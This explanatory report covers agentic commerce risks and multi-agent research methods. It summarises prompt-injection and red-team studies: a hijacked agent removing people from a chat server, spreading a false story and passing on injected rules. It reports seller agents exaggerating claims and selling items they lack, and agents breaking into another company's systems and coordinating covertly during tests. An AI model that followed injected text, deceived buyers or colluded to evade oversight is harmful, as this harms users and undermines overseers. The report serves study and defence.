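An AI model receives instructions and information in the same text. The traveller's request for a quiet room, the booking site's search results and the hotel's description all end up in one context, and the model has to work out which parts to obey. Developers can mark outside text and train the model to give it less authority, but they can't guarantee that the model will do so. An ordinary booking program avoids this problem because it displays a hotel's description without acting on it.

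In prompt injection, someone plants text where an agent will read it, to make the agent follow their instructions instead of its user's. An agent deceived by a false claim still serves its user but relies on wrong facts. Pressure and persuasion can influence an agent even when every stated fact is true.

| Method | Example in a hotel's description | What would protect the traveller |
|---|---|---|
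| Prompt injection | Hidden text contains an order to book this hotel. | The agent treats the page only as information. |
| False claim | The hotel invents an award or fifty good reviews. | Someone checks the claim against a reliable record. |
| Pressure or persuasion | The hotel truthfully mentions that two rooms are left and urges a quick decision. | The agent compares other offers first. |

*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (2026) uses a similar distinction for messages between competing agents. A message counts as deception if it makes a specific claim that is demonstrably false, and as manipulation if it relies on pressure or misleading framing without such a claim.

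In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), Shapira, Wendler and colleagues call prompt injection a structural feature of agents based on language models, not a bug that developers can simply fix. In a public competition described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026), 464 people made 272,000 attempts against 13 leading models. Most attempts failed, but every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, both of which now have successors. Even the low rate is a problem when attackers can easily make many attempts. If each attempt independently had a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who made 200 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

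According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI security company Gray Swan held such competitions repeatedly up to August 2026, with scenarios that included unintended payments.

Claims that look like evidence seem to influence models more than open sales pressure does. *Incumbent Advantage* (2026) tested whether advertising text could make three models recommend an invented brand over a well-known one with identical specifications. Appeals to experts or satisfied customers succeeded 50–73% of the time, while scarcity and similar sales tactics succeeded about 10–13% of the time. A real clinical trial is a good reason to choose a product, but a model cannot tell from the description whether the trial took place.

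Persuasive wording can also let sellers charge agents much more without making a false claim. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) paired a product with a persuasive sentence and raised its price until models chose it only half the time. Six kinds of sentence each won at least 95% of choices when prices were equal, but the price increase needed to bring that down to half ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. One of the strongest effects came from saying that nine in ten buyers keep one product and that one in ten return the other, although these statements give the same information. Most of the models tested were older, such as GPT-4o.

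### Magentic Marketplace

*Magentic Marketplace*, a study by Microsoft researchers (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), tested these tactics in a simulated market where each customer had an assistant agent and each business had a service agent. Customers wanted food from Mexican restaurants in one version and to hire contractors in another. The larger markets had 100 customers and 300 businesses, all invented.

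A customer might ask for two dishes from a restaurant with outdoor seating. Her agent searches for restaurants and asks some of them about prices and seating. The restaurants' agents reply and send order proposals, and her agent pays for one. At the start, her agent has no information about which restaurants fit her request or what they charge, and the restaurants do not know her budget.

The researchers measured each customer's gain as

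V × F − p,

where p is the price paid, V is twice the average price of the requested items, and F is 1 if the purchase meets every request and 0 otherwise. If the dishes cost $20 on average, V is $40. A customer who pays $18 for a suitable meal gains $22, but if the restaurant has no outdoor seating, she loses the whole $18.

In the best possible outcome, every customer buys from the cheapest business that meets all her requests. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came very close to this when the market gave each agent the three best-matching businesses. Agents did worse when they had to write their own searches and page through the results, so finding suitable businesses seems to have been harder for them than judging the offers. Even then, the leading commercial models did better than a simple rule of choosing the cheapest restaurant that serves the right dishes, without checking its amenities.

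When a search returned 100 businesses instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 was set to minimal reasoning, so it could probably have done better. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they found. Gemini 2.5 Flash contacted all of them, but contacting more businesses did not lead to better purchases.

Bansal and colleagues let some businesses put dishonest text in their descriptions. The tactics were false credentials, invented reviews, scare stories about competitors, and a weaker and a stronger form of prompt injection.

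| Assistant's model | False credentials, invented reviews and scare stories | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Practically no effect | Practically no effect |
| GPT-4.1 | Little effect | Little effect |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Little effect | Some effect from the stronger form in the restaurant market |
| GPT-4o | Payments to dishonest businesses rose | Dishonest businesses often received all the payments |
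| GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B | Payments rose, especially with false credentials and invented reviews | Dishonest businesses often received all the payments |

Every model also favored the first proposal it received, a weakness that businesses could exploit without dishonesty. Agents accepted the first proposal 60–100% of the time and rarely chose the third. Bansal and colleagues estimated that answering first gave a business a 10- to 30-fold advantage. GPT-4.1 showed the weakest preference, in the contractor market, but still chose the first proposal 60% of the time and the third 13%. Even Sonnet 4.5, which resisted manipulation, accepted the first proposal every time in some tests.

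An agent that always accepts the first offer can cost its customer money unless the offers are equally good. Suppose three guesthouses offer a room for 90, 100 and 110 euros. The customer pays 100 euros on average if the replies arrive in random order, and 110 if the most expensive guesthouse has the fastest agent. Guesthouses would then gain more from replying quickly than from lowering their prices.

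### What newer models do

Newer models have replaced all the leading ones in Microsoft's experiment, and some later results suggest that capable models depend less on the order of a list. In *PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026), 28 models chose among real New York hotels. Five small or weak models picked the first hotel in 88–100% of tasks, whatever its price or quality. The other 23, including GPT-5.4, did not. But the models saw all the hotels at once, so the test does not show whether a current agent would wait for a second proposal.

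Current models can also choose tools by list order when descriptions become useless. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) set up a market of ten real data tools that competed to answer questions about Amazon products. Each tool had a seller agent that could rewrite its description before each of 19 rounds. The agent was instructed only to get the tool selected more often, with no mention of honesty. Agents based on Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol then chose tools from the descriptions alone. The researchers had already run every tool, so they knew which ones could answer each question.

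All five models tested as sellers came to write tool descriptions that promised more than the tools usually delivered. Four models exaggerated mildly, and buyers still found tools that worked. When Gemini 3.8 Flash was the seller, about half the data it promised was missing from the sample output it had seen. Gemini sellers also copied popular competitors until their descriptions looked much the same.

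Buyers then chose the first tool in the list 61–79% of the time, depending on the market. The share of Amazon questions they answered fell from 89% to about 30%, close to the 28% expected from random choice. The best tool's share of choices dropped from about 63% to 11%. In a second market, for Instagram data, the share of questions they answered fell from 77% to 40%.

Adding one sentence to the seller agents' instructions, limiting their claims to what their tools returned, made Gemini's exaggeration mild. But sellers write these instructions and may leave that sentence out. Buyers in this market also had no ratings or past results to consult, though a real booking site would usually provide them.

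Agents also make promises they cannot keep. *BazaarBench* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) simulated a second-hand market with 100 agents, 20 of which ran on the model under test. Their ordinary instructions told them to list only items they owned and to describe them truthfully. Even so, in 15% of the tested sellers' deals, the platform recorded a completed sale although the item was unavailable or in worse condition than advertised. All five models tested sometimes promised one item to several buyers.

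When the researchers instructed the sellers to exploit other traders, the share rose to 33%. It rose from 14% to 55% for GPT-5.4 but only from 13% to 16% for the newer GPT-5.5, so models differ greatly in how much they comply with a dishonest owner.

### Six agents with email and other real tools

In early 2026, Shapira and colleagues gave six agents email accounts, file storage, a chat server and control of their own virtual computers. Four ran on Kimi K2.5 and two on Claude Opus 4.6, models that have since been replaced. For two weeks, 20 researchers used the agents and tried to make them fail.

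In one case, a researcher persuaded Ash, an agent the researcher did not own, to adopt a set of rules that the researcher could change later. After the researcher added harmful rules, Ash removed people from the chat server and tried to get other agents to shut down. It also shared the rules with another agent unprompted. Shapira and colleagues do not show that the second agent obeyed the rules, so it is unclear how far the attack would have spread.

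After the two weeks, a researcher posing as Ash's owner told it a false and damaging story about someone and asked it to spread the story widely. Ash emailed its whole contact list, and recipients were asking about the story within minutes. Ash also tried to publish it on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, but could not post because of an unrelated suspension.

The agents also refused many requests. One decoded a disguised message, recognised it as an attempt to steal data, and refused to forward it to other agents. The same agent rejected more than a dozen variations of a request that carried fake signs of authority. Others refused to forge the sender of an email or to alter stored emails.

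Some refusals rested on weak reasoning. Two agents, Doug and Mira, received an email claiming that a thief had taken over their owner's accounts. They correctly rejected it as a trick, but they checked by messaging the owner's chat account, which a thief would have controlled if the email had been true. Each then treated the other's agreement as confirmation, although both relied on the same account.

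In another case, a researcher asked Doug and Mira separately to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. When the two exchanged summaries of their work, Doug warned Mira that the request looked like manipulation, and they agreed to be more careful. The warning was useful, but it spread much as Ash's false story did, from one agent to others that had not seen the evidence. Agents that believe one another's warnings too easily can therefore be turned against an innocent person.

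These cases show what can happen but not how often. The researchers were looking for failures, did not record every unsuccessful attempt, and started most of the agents' activity themselves.

### How one misled agent can pass a falsehood on

An agent that reads a false notice that a guesthouse has bedbugs may repeat it to the agent of its user's friend. The second agent then receives the false claim from a source it trusts.

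An agent that reads product reviews may also write them. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026) includes a test in which a product review contains text meant to make an agent post its own negative review, with invented safety hazards. If that works, the next agent to read the reviews finds two warnings that look independent but have the same origin.

A false claim about a guesthouse can affect other agents through bookings even if no agent repeats it. The misled agent cancels its reservation, the booking site ranks the guesthouse lower because of the cancellation, and other agents stop considering it. Similarly, a false claim that a guesthouse is popular can become true once enough agents have booked because of it.

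A prompt injection can be written to copy itself from one agent to another. *SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in agentic commerce, describes experiments in which one compromised agent put the injected instructions into its messages and the agents that received them passed them on.

A simple calculation shows when a falsehood dies out. If each misled agent reaches k new agents, and each of these believes the falsehood and passes it on with probability p, then one misled agent leads to kp more on average. As long as kp is below 1, the expected total is

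1 + kp + (kp)² + … = 1/(1 − kp).

If each misled agent contacts 20 others and has a 3% chance of misleading each one, it misleads 0.6 others on average, and the expected total is 2.5 agents. With 50 contacts, the average rises to 1.5, and the expected total keeps growing until the agents run out of new contacts. Limiting how many others an agent can message may therefore help as much as making each agent more sceptical.

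Labels showing where information came from would lower p. Mao and colleagues recommend marking text written by other agents and recording the source of everything an agent stores in long-term memory. An agent could then see that two warnings about bedbugs came from the same notice.

Checking goods before accepting them also limits the damage and makes cheating less profitable. In BazaarBench, sellers earned an average of $20 a week under ordinary instructions and $33 when told to exploit others. Wang and colleagues then recalculated the results, assuming that every inspection revealed any missing or misdescribed item and that the buyer refused it. Sellers given exploitative instructions then earned only slightly more than those given honest ones, $18.18 compared with $17.65. Real inspections would miss some problems, and buyers of shipped goods in the simulation could not inspect them at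 all.

Platforms can check claims too. Tang and colleagues suggest that a marketplace show each tool's description alongside what the tool actually returned. A hotel site could similarly show how many guests complained that an advertised pool did not exist.

A signed record of what the user has allowed can limit how much a misled agent spends, but the agent cannot use it to tell that a hotel invented its award. Mao and colleagues compared eight payment protocols and related interfaces for agents. None fully covered all five kinds of threat in their survey: corrupted decisions, unauthorised payments, untrustworthy agents, market manipulation and breaches of regulation.

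The survey proposes several layers of defence, including filtering incoming text, checking each action against the task, keeping payment credentials out of the model's reach, and monitoring the market for unusual patterns. It focuses on cryptocurrency and automated online services and describes some of its 12 routes of attack as speculative, so it is more useful for identifying what could go wrong with a hotel booking than for estimating how likely that is.

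### Whether this is ordinary fraud with new victims

People have long cheated one another online with fake reviews, false credentials and goods that do not exist. Wang and colleagues mention an eBay seller who sent empty packages and Facebook Marketplace sellers who handed over goods after seeing fake payment confirmations. Ratings, refunds and inspections exist to deal with such fraud and can also protect people who use agents. Sonnet 4.5's results suggest that a good model may also be harder to fool than a tired traveller.

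Prompt injection resembles emails that pretend to come from the boss, but people vary more than copies of a model do. If such an email fools one employee in a hundred, the other 99 may notice it and warn her. If 10,000 travellers' agents run on one model and a hotel's hidden text works on it, most of them may make the same wrong booking that night. The average success rates from the public competition are therefore a poor guide to how many agents a particular text would mislead.

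Using different models would reduce this risk but not remove it, because some attack strategies in the competition worked on several model families. Mao and colleagues similarly point out that having a second model check the first fails if both have the same weakness. Shared models also help the defence, since a developer that fixes a weakness can protect all its users at once, which nobody can do for all human travellers.

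False claims by dishonest sellers therefore look mostly like ordinary fraud, while an attack that misleads thousands of similar agents at once is a more serious change. The exaggerated tool descriptions are least like fraud, because no person set out to deceive anyone. A guesthouse owner who asks her agent only for more bookings could end up advertising a pool she does not have. Tang and colleagues suggest testing how honestly a model sells before anyone uses it as a seller.

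## Models, simulations and experiments for studying agent interactions

A developer can check how honestly one agent sells by comparing its descriptions with the goods. Predicting what a large group of agents will do is harder. Researchers have several methods for this, which can lead to different answers to the same question.

Suppose a thousand travellers in Vienna have told their agents to book a flight to Lisbon next Friday. Ten equally good flights with 100 free seats each go on sale at midnight, and all the agents order at once. An agent that finds its flight full has to start again. Will the agents crowd onto the same flights?

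| Method | What it could reveal about the thousand agents |
|---|---|
| Game theory | Whether any agent would gain by choosing another flight |
| Models of learning and selection | How crowding changes over many Fridays, or as users switch assistants |
| Network analysis | Whether agents copy choices from one another |
| Simulated markets | What agents do when they have to search, compare and pay |
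| Controlled experiments | Whether a shared tip or a shared model causes crowding |
| Field trials | Whether crowding also happens with real travellers and seats |
| Studies of incidents | Failures that nobody had thought to test for |

### Game theory and the design of market rules

Game theory assumes that each agent knows what it can gain and chooses accordingly. If 100 agents book each flight, everyone has a seat and nobody gains by switching, so an even split is a Nash equilibrium. According to *The Coordination Gap* (2026), Rosenthal showed in 1973 that such an equilibrium always exists in congestion games, in which an agent's payoff depends on how many others use the same resource.

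His proof uses a single total, called a potential. Let c(n) be the cost to each agent on a flight that n agents have ordered, here the chance of finding it full. The potential is the sum, over all flights, of

c(1) + c(2) + … + c(n).

If an agent moves from a flight with 120 orders to one with 80, the potential loses c(120) and gains c(81). The agent's own chance of missing out changes by the same amount, from one in six to zero. Every switch that helps an agent therefore lowers the potential. Because the potential cannot fall forever, agents that switch one at a time must reach an equilibrium. The proof does not cover agents that all switch at once, as the commuting agents did when they overshot from one road to the other.

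The theory also does not determine which agent takes which flight. Picking flights at random is another equilibrium, because no agent can gain by choosing differently, but on average about 38 of the thousand agents find their flight full. The theory rules out the worst case, in which all thousand order the same flight and 900 miss out, because any of them would gain by switching. However, the GPT agents on the crowded road stayed there for 100 days, even though they too would have gained by switching.

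Other experiments show language models departing from equilibrium. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), agents played one game about sharing a network and another about how much to produce. They tended to cooperate when the prompt covered several rounds and the game allowed everyone to gain, but the results depended on the prompt and the model. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) found that agents competing for a scarce resource coordinated no better than people or simple rules. As Chong and colleagues point out, its groups had only three or four agents, so it is weak evidence about groups of a thousand.

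Theoretical models can include agents that do not choose well. *Games with Rational and Herding Players* (2026) models commuters choosing between two routes, some rationally and others by herding. When herding commuters are in the minority, the rational ones can offset their effect, and traffic flows as efficiently as it would without herding. When they are in the majority, there are also equilibria in which all the rational commuters take one route and all the herding commuters take the other. Something similar happened when five people shared the roads with 15 GPT agents, although the agents were probably reacting to a warning rather than following a crowd.

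Researchers can also start from the outcome they want and look for rules that give agents a reason to produce it, which economists call mechanism design. The charge for a second seat hold is a simple example. It works only if the designer knows roughly how much travellers value a spare seat, since a charge of 6 points would not deter someone who values it at 20.

Agents might eventually design such rules themselves. Marro's *Benchmarking automated mechanism design* describes a study of whether agents that distrust one another can design, negotiate and follow game-theoretic protocols. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funded the study.

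### Economic models in which the agent has its own aims

The flight example treats each traveller and her agent as a single player. Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins (2024), in *Generative AI as Economic Agents*, argue that economists should often model them separately, because the AI may have different information and different aims. In their framework, each user exchanges messages with her agent and then acts. The payoffs are

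user: u(a, ω) − c(τ)

agent: v(τ, ω)

where a stands for everyone's actions, ω for the facts of the situation, τ for the conversation and c(τ) for what the conversation costs the user. The agent's payoff does not include a, because developers typically reward an agent for how helpful its answer seems at the time. How the trip turns out does not count. Immorlica and colleagues show that a user may then gain nothing from an agent even if everything it tells her is true, because it overemphasises surprising features.

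A user may also have to misstate her wishes to get what she wants. Suppose a traveller values a direct flight at 50 points and a cheap connection at 60. Her agent's developer has built in a 20-point penalty for connections to avoid complaints about missed ones. If she states her values truthfully, the agent scores the connection at 40 and chooses the direct flight. If she says the connection is worth 80, the agent scores it at 60 and chooses it. But she has to know about the penalty to do this, and Immorlica and colleagues show that such misstatements can backfire when the user does not know which options exist.

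The framework is useful for asking who gains and who loses from AI agents, but it assumes that the user can veto every action that matters and that agents do not deal with one another directly. Both assumptions were more realistic in 2024. For example, a traveller whose agent books while she sleeps cannot veto the booking before it is made. The paper mentions agents with more freedom as a possible extension.

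### Models of learning and selection

Learning models describe how agents' choices change with experience. For example, flights to Lisbon go on sale every week, so agents that crowd one flight this Friday may avoid it next Friday. These models take little compute to run for thousands of rounds, but they assume a particular way of learning.

That assumption failed badly in the road experiment. Ezaki and colleagues compared their GPT agents with a standard learning model, in which simulated commuters favour the road that has been faster for them. Publishing yesterday's travel times brought the GPT agents closer to a 50:50 split between the roads, and their average distance from it fell from 48 to 23 percentage points. In the learning model, the same information increased the distance from 6 to 44 points. The model also treated the tip with a warning like the tip without one, because it could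 not represent the warning.

Selection models instead track which kinds of agent become more common. Suppose assistants that hold one seat compete for users with assistants that hold two, and each kind gains users in proportion to its payoff. In the seat-holding example, holding two has a payoff roughly 5% higher, whatever the others do. If 1% of assistants hold two seats at first, about half will after 100 rounds, even if no developer intended this.

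Real change could be much slower than a model of gradual selection predicts, because users who see only their own results may never notice that another assistant does better. It could also be much faster, because one software update can change millions of agents overnight.

### Network analysis

Researchers use network analysis to map which agents are in contact and estimate how far a mistake can spread. A falsehood dies out if each misled agent misleads fewer than one other on average, but the average number of contacts can be a poor guide to whether this will happen. Suppose 90 agents have 2 contacts each and 10 agents have 32, so the average is 5. If each contact has a 10% chance of believing the falsehood, an agent with the average number of contacts would mislead only 0.5 others, but the 10 highly connected agents could keep the falsehood spreading because each would mislead about three.

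However, messages reach well-connected agents more often. If k is an agent's number of contacts and the links are otherwise random, an agent that receives a message has on average

(mean of k² − mean of k) / mean of k = (106 − 5) / 5 = 20.2

further contacts. Each misled agent then misleads about two others, and the falsehood spreads. Limiting the ten well-connected agents would do more good than making the same change to ten others.

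In the midnight sale, a map of messages would show no links because the agents don't message one another, even though every order affects the other travellers. Researchers could instead link each agent to the flights it chooses. They would still have to distinguish influence from similarity, because a hundred instances of one model can independently choose the same flight and look as if they were imitating one another.

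Records from real platforms have another problem, which *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies* (Lee, Bu and colleagues, 2026) explains using Moltbook, the social network for AI agents. Moltbook's public posts show many agents interacting, but not how much of the content the agents decided on themselves and how much their users told them to write.

### Simulated markets and other testbeds

A testbed is a simulated or closed environment in which researchers run agents together and measure their joint behaviour. It can include steps that a game leaves out, such as searching for flights. In Microsoft's Magentic Marketplace, agents tended to accept the first proposal they received. Researchers could not have observed this in a game that gives every agent the same list of options.

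Paliskara and colleagues list testbeds for several kinds of problem. GovSim tests whether agents use a shared resource sustainably, DPBench tests when agents block one another over shared resources, and CalBench gives each person a separate agent for scheduling meetings. GovSim and DPBench score agents by points in a game, so it can be hard to tell what a low score would mean for a user.

The software that runs a testbed can itself affect the results. In the simulated clinic in *Worse Together*, the software removed an agent for the rest of the run after five empty replies in a row. With GPT-5.6-terra, this happened in 118 of the 120 runs in which agents could not message each other. Some patients then called an agent that no longer answered, including at least 63 urgent patients, none of whom got an appointment in time. A real clinic might have restarted the agent or had a receptionist pick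 up the phone, so part of that failure was due to the testbed.

In a flight testbed, agents may crowd onto one flight just because they all see it at the top of the search results. Real booking sites also rank their results, so researchers should run the test both with the same order for every agent and with the order shuffled for each one.

### Controlled experiments on groups

A controlled experiment changes one thing, such as a sentence in a broadcast, and keeps the rest the same. This is the best way to find out what causes crowding, as long as researchers compare whole groups. Agents in one group affect each other, so their choices are not independent evidence. The main part of the road experiment produced 118,000 decisions, but from only 40 groups.

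Ezaki and colleagues ran 24 groups that mixed people and agents, in eight sets of three. In all eight sets, traffic became more uneven as the share of agents rose. If agents made no difference, the chance of this would be 1 in 2⁸, or 1 in 256. But some sets shared a recruitment period, so they may not have been fully independent. When the researchers treated related sets as one, the chance rose to 1 in 16, and to 1 in 4 under the strictest grouping. The pattern is still plausible, given how consistently the agents avoided one road, but there is much less evidence for it than 240 people making 40 choices each would suggest.

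A group's average can also hide why it did badly. Let f be the share of commuters who choose the road that was emptier the day before. The mean travel time is then

60 + 160 × [(mean of f − ½)² + variance of f].

The squared term measures a constant bias towards or away from that road, and the variance measures how much the response changes from day to day. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the warning added 12.5 minutes by strengthening the bias and saved 9.8 minutes by making behaviour steadier. These effects largely offset each other, so the average rose by only about 3 minutes and the warning looked almost harmless.

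An experiment's results may also depend on details the researchers did not mean to test, such as the instruction to consider how other drivers might react.

### Field trials with real goods

Real travellers have their own preferences, not ones written by a researcher, and they may complain, cancel or book without an agent. A field trial can therefore show whether an effect found in the laboratory matters in practice. Anthropic's Project Deal tested bargaining in this way, with volunteers who traded their own belongings.

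Random assignment is harder to interpret in a market than in a drug trial, where one patient's pill usually doesn't affect other patients. If half the travellers receive a better agent and get better seats, they may have taken those seats from the other half. The trial would show that the better agent helps its user, but not what happens when everyone has one. To find that out, an airline would have to compare whole flights or routes, which would require many more travellers.

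Field trials can also harm people. To limit the harm, an airline could let agents compete for real seats on only a few routes with frequent flights, where a traveller who doesn't get a seat can take the next flight. But the results might not apply to the last flight before Christmas, when crowding would matter most.

### What incidents can reveal

Incidents can reveal failures that nobody planned to study. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson reviews three cases for the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity that supports research on cooperation and AI. In one, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face during a security test and shared methods on a hidden message board. In another, copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 used public code repositories to coordinate during UK government tests. In the third, a hacking group split a spying campaign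 into harmless-looking tasks and gave them to separate Claude agents.

Anderson draws four lessons:

- A group can be unsafe even if each agent seems safe.
- Many copies of a model can go wrong together in the same situation.
- Groups of rogue agents may tend towards more ambitious goals than single agents.
- Training that prevents conflict between agents may encourage collusion, and the reverse.

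The hacking campaign supports the first lesson well, because Anthropic's monitoring missed tasks that looked harmless individually. The third lesson is more speculative, because Anderson acknowledges that the agents in the Hugging Face case kept to the modest goal of finding the answers to their test.

Causes are also hard to establish from incidents. One OpenAI agent gave its peers' behaviour as a reason to continue the attack, but the agents that found the message board may already have been looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI had turned off its monitoring for these tests and used models that refused fewer hacking requests, so ordinary products might behave differently.

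In each of these computer security cases, all the agents worked for one company or one group of hackers, so the cases provide little evidence about agents that act for different people or organisations. Collections of incidents are also unlikely to include crowded flights, because a traveller who hears that a flight is full has nothing to report.

### A test of the thousand flight bookings

A convincing answer to the question about the thousand agents would need several comparisons.

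| What varies | Settings | What the comparison would reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | 10, 100 and 1,000, with seats in proportion | Whether crowding is more than chance |
| Mix of models | One model; several from one company; models from rival companies | Whether variety spreads the bookings |
| Shared information | None; last week's bookings; a tip naming the emptiest flight; the same tip with a warning | Which messages make agents choose alike |
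| Who chooses | Separate agents with and without messages; a coordinator; people; people and agents together | Whether the problem comes from having separate agents, or from having AI agents at all |

Chance causes less crowding in large groups, so the number of agents in a test matters. If ten agents choose at random among ten flights with one seat each, about 35% of them don't get a seat. The share falls to about 12% with 100 agents and ten seats per flight, and to about 4% with 1,000 agents and 100 seats per flight. If all the agents choose the same flight, 90% don't get a seat in any of these cases. In a test with only ten agents, researchers could therefore mistake chance crowding for a shared habit, or the reverse.

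If the flights were identical, a coordinator could put 100 travellers on each, so the test would be too easy for it. Each traveller should have a preferred departure time, and a few should have an urgent reason, such as a wedding. The researchers should also give the coordinator the same instructions as the separate agents. If they add a rule that helps the separate agents, they should try it on the coordinator too.

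People should play during the same weeks as the agents and for the same rewards, unlike in the road experiment. They do not need to know how many agents they face. In Ezaki and colleagues' groups of people and AI agents, people guessed that 63–69% of the players were AI, whether the actual share was 25% or 75%.

Each group should play for perhaps 30 simulated Fridays and count as one observation, because what happens on one Friday affects the next. Ten groups per setting would be a reasonable start. Before the test, the researchers should write down what counts as crowding, for example that clearly more travellers miss out than under random choice in at least nine of the ten groups.

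Researchers should then report who was harmed. If 10% of travellers miss their flight, they could be a random tenth of the group, or they could all be users of one model or people who booked by hand. Researchers should give separate results for users of each model, people who booked by hand and travellers with urgent reasons to fly, along with the number of seats the airline failed to sell.

### Practical limits

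Such tests require a lot of computation. A single pass through the 74 benchmark scenarios of *Worse Together* with separate Opus 5 agents uses 3.4 billion tokens. Paliskara and colleagues estimate that a pass through every arrangement takes 5.4 billion tokens and, if the runs are done one after another, about 370 hours.

In the flight test, one setting with 1,000 separate agents, 30 Fridays and ten groups would need 300,000 decisions. The table contains 24 settings (three mixes of models, four kinds of information, with and without messages). Together they would take about 7 billion tokens at 1,000 tokens per decision, which is a low estimate for an agent that has to search. It would make more sense to test every combination with 100 agents and repeat only the most informative ones with 1,000.

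Safety tests rarely put agents from rival companies together. According to Anderson, the reports companies published with new models up to August 2026 contained very few tests with several agents, mainly the arena version of Vending-Bench and some basic tests for Claude Opus 5. Independent researchers can put rival models into one simulation, but a test of GPT and Claude models only partly tests the products travellers use, because a booking product also has its own instructions, memory and search tools, which outsiders usually cannot copy.

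Most large tests also replace the users with AI models or written descriptions. Simulated users answer at once and rarely forget a constraint, such as having to be home by nine. Real users may change their minds when a price rises, and some will notice mistakes that a simulated user accepts. AI judges, such as the one that identified unsupported claims in *Worse Together*, may also differ from people, and researchers need to compare their judgements with human ratings to find out.

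Finally, models change before most studies of them are finished. Developers can easily release several new generations of a model during a two-year grant to test it.

### The research programmes of 2026

The call for proposals that Google DeepMind and its partners opened in June 2026 tries to fill some of these gaps. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* names four priority areas:

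- **Sandboxes and testbeds:** realistic, repeatable environments such as virtual marketplaces and workflows that involve several organisations.
- **The science of agent networks:** how groups gain new abilities, how networks fail, and how to detect dangerous properties of a whole population.
- **Agent infrastructure:** stress tests of the systems that agents use for identity, reputation and commitments.
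- **Oversight and control:** ways to monitor agents in use and limit the harm they cause together.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's funding call, *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*, is supported by Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm. It offers grants of up to $300,000 or up to $1 million for projects of one to two years. Companies may take part but cannot lead a project, and applicants must explain why commercial interests are unlikely to solve the problem. The call's $10 million would pay for ten of the largest grants, so it could fund several good testbeds but probably not one that covers every company's agents. The funders planned to choose projects in autumn 2026, and no awards appear to be public so far.

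ARIA is also spending £49.8 million on its own programme, *Scaling Trust*, which funds research and tools that let agents coordinate securely on people's behalf. Its main feature is the Arena, a physical space in the UK where agents will run organisations in a small economy, make payments, operate machines and sell real products. Some teams will compete to run the most successful organisation. Others, known as red teams, will earn rewards for finding weaknesses. ARIA is building the Arena with Andon Labs (which created Vending-Bench), BT6 and Amodo Design. It planned to launch the Arena in the third quarter of 2026 but now expects to do so in early 2027.

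The Arena could combine the realism of a field trial with deliberate attacks, which few studies have done. But teams competing for a prize pool of several million pounds will probably behave differently from people booking a holiday, so the results will be better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often things go wrong.

ARIA's *Funded projects* lists seven projects on tools, including a centre for cryptographic infrastructure, a system for reasoning about the security of protocols between agents, and watermarks in the movements of robots. Two other teams work on theory and are exploring ideas such as a model that learns to produce a checkable proof with each answer. Much of this research aims to protect agents from cheating, which is valuable, but a thousand honest agents with secure payments could still all choose the same flight.

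Lee and colleagues proposed in November 2026 that researchers study "AI agent societies" as a subject in its own right. In their definition, a society has four properties:

| Property | Meaning | Would the thousand booking agents have it? |
|---|---|---|
| Individual objectives | Each agent pursues its own or its user's interests, even against the group's. | Yes |
| Rules and governance | The agents act under shared rules with consequences for breaking them. | Only if they use the same platform or follow common rules |
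| Autonomy | The agents make the decisions themselves. | Yes, if users leave the choice of flight to them |
| Scale and complexity | Many agents interact over a long time. | Not in a single midnight sale |

Lee and colleagues argue that no existing system fully has all four properties. Simulated markets usually give agents their own objectives but contain few agents. One social simulation has 10,000 agents, but their objectives are cooperative. To study a society of agents properly, researchers would need to make each property a setting they can adjust, such as how often a platform audits its agents. They would then look at four kinds of behaviour: buying and selling, conflicts of interest, unsafe or unethical acts, and effects on the whole system.

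The definition is a useful checklist for a testbed, but it leaves out some of the most important cases. Agents that meet on the open internet without common rules do not count as a society, and neither do the trading programs in the flash crash, which followed fixed strategies. Both can still cause serious harm. The definition fits best where one platform owner can set and change the rules.

### Theory first or experiment first

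The strongest reason to start with theory is that its results can still hold after a model is replaced. Any agent that serves its traveller well does better by holding two free seats than one, so researchers don't have to repeat that calculation for each new version of a model. ARIA wants the theoretical part of its programme to help researchers move from "empirical to theory-driven guarantees", since a test can only show that a system withstood the attacks that someone tried.

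Theory can also make a small experiment more informative. Before running any agents, Chong and colleagues worked out what should happen in the minority game if the better agents all followed one rule or if they divided themselves between the two sides. With six better agents in a group of 11, the better agents would score 0.30 points per round less than the weaker agents under the first assumption and 0.36 more under the second. In the experiment, they scored 0.33 less. Even with only two runs, this is fairly good evidence that they did not divide themselves well.

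But the same result fitted a third explanation, in which the better agents share a rule that ignores what the weaker ones do. This explanation predicted a score 0.28 lower. The experiment could not distinguish between the two remaining explanations. This matters because a better model is much less useful if it ignores how other agents behave.

The argument for starting with experiments is that theorists have to decide in advance what agents respond to. The standard learning model of the two roads did not account for a warning sentence, which mattered more than anything else in the broadcast. No one would have deduced from payoffs that GPT-6 Luna would get stuck on one road at its default reasoning setting.

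Which method should come first depends on why the harm might arise. When agents cause harm because they benefit from it, as when they hold spare seats, theory can identify the problem and suggest a charge, and an airline can go almost directly to a trial on a few routes. The thousand agents that order at midnight have no incentive to crowd. Theory shows that they could all have a seat, but whether they will depends on how particular AI models read particular messages, so experiments should come first. Researchers will have to repeat them whenever the models change.

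## Identity, permission, records and allocation rules

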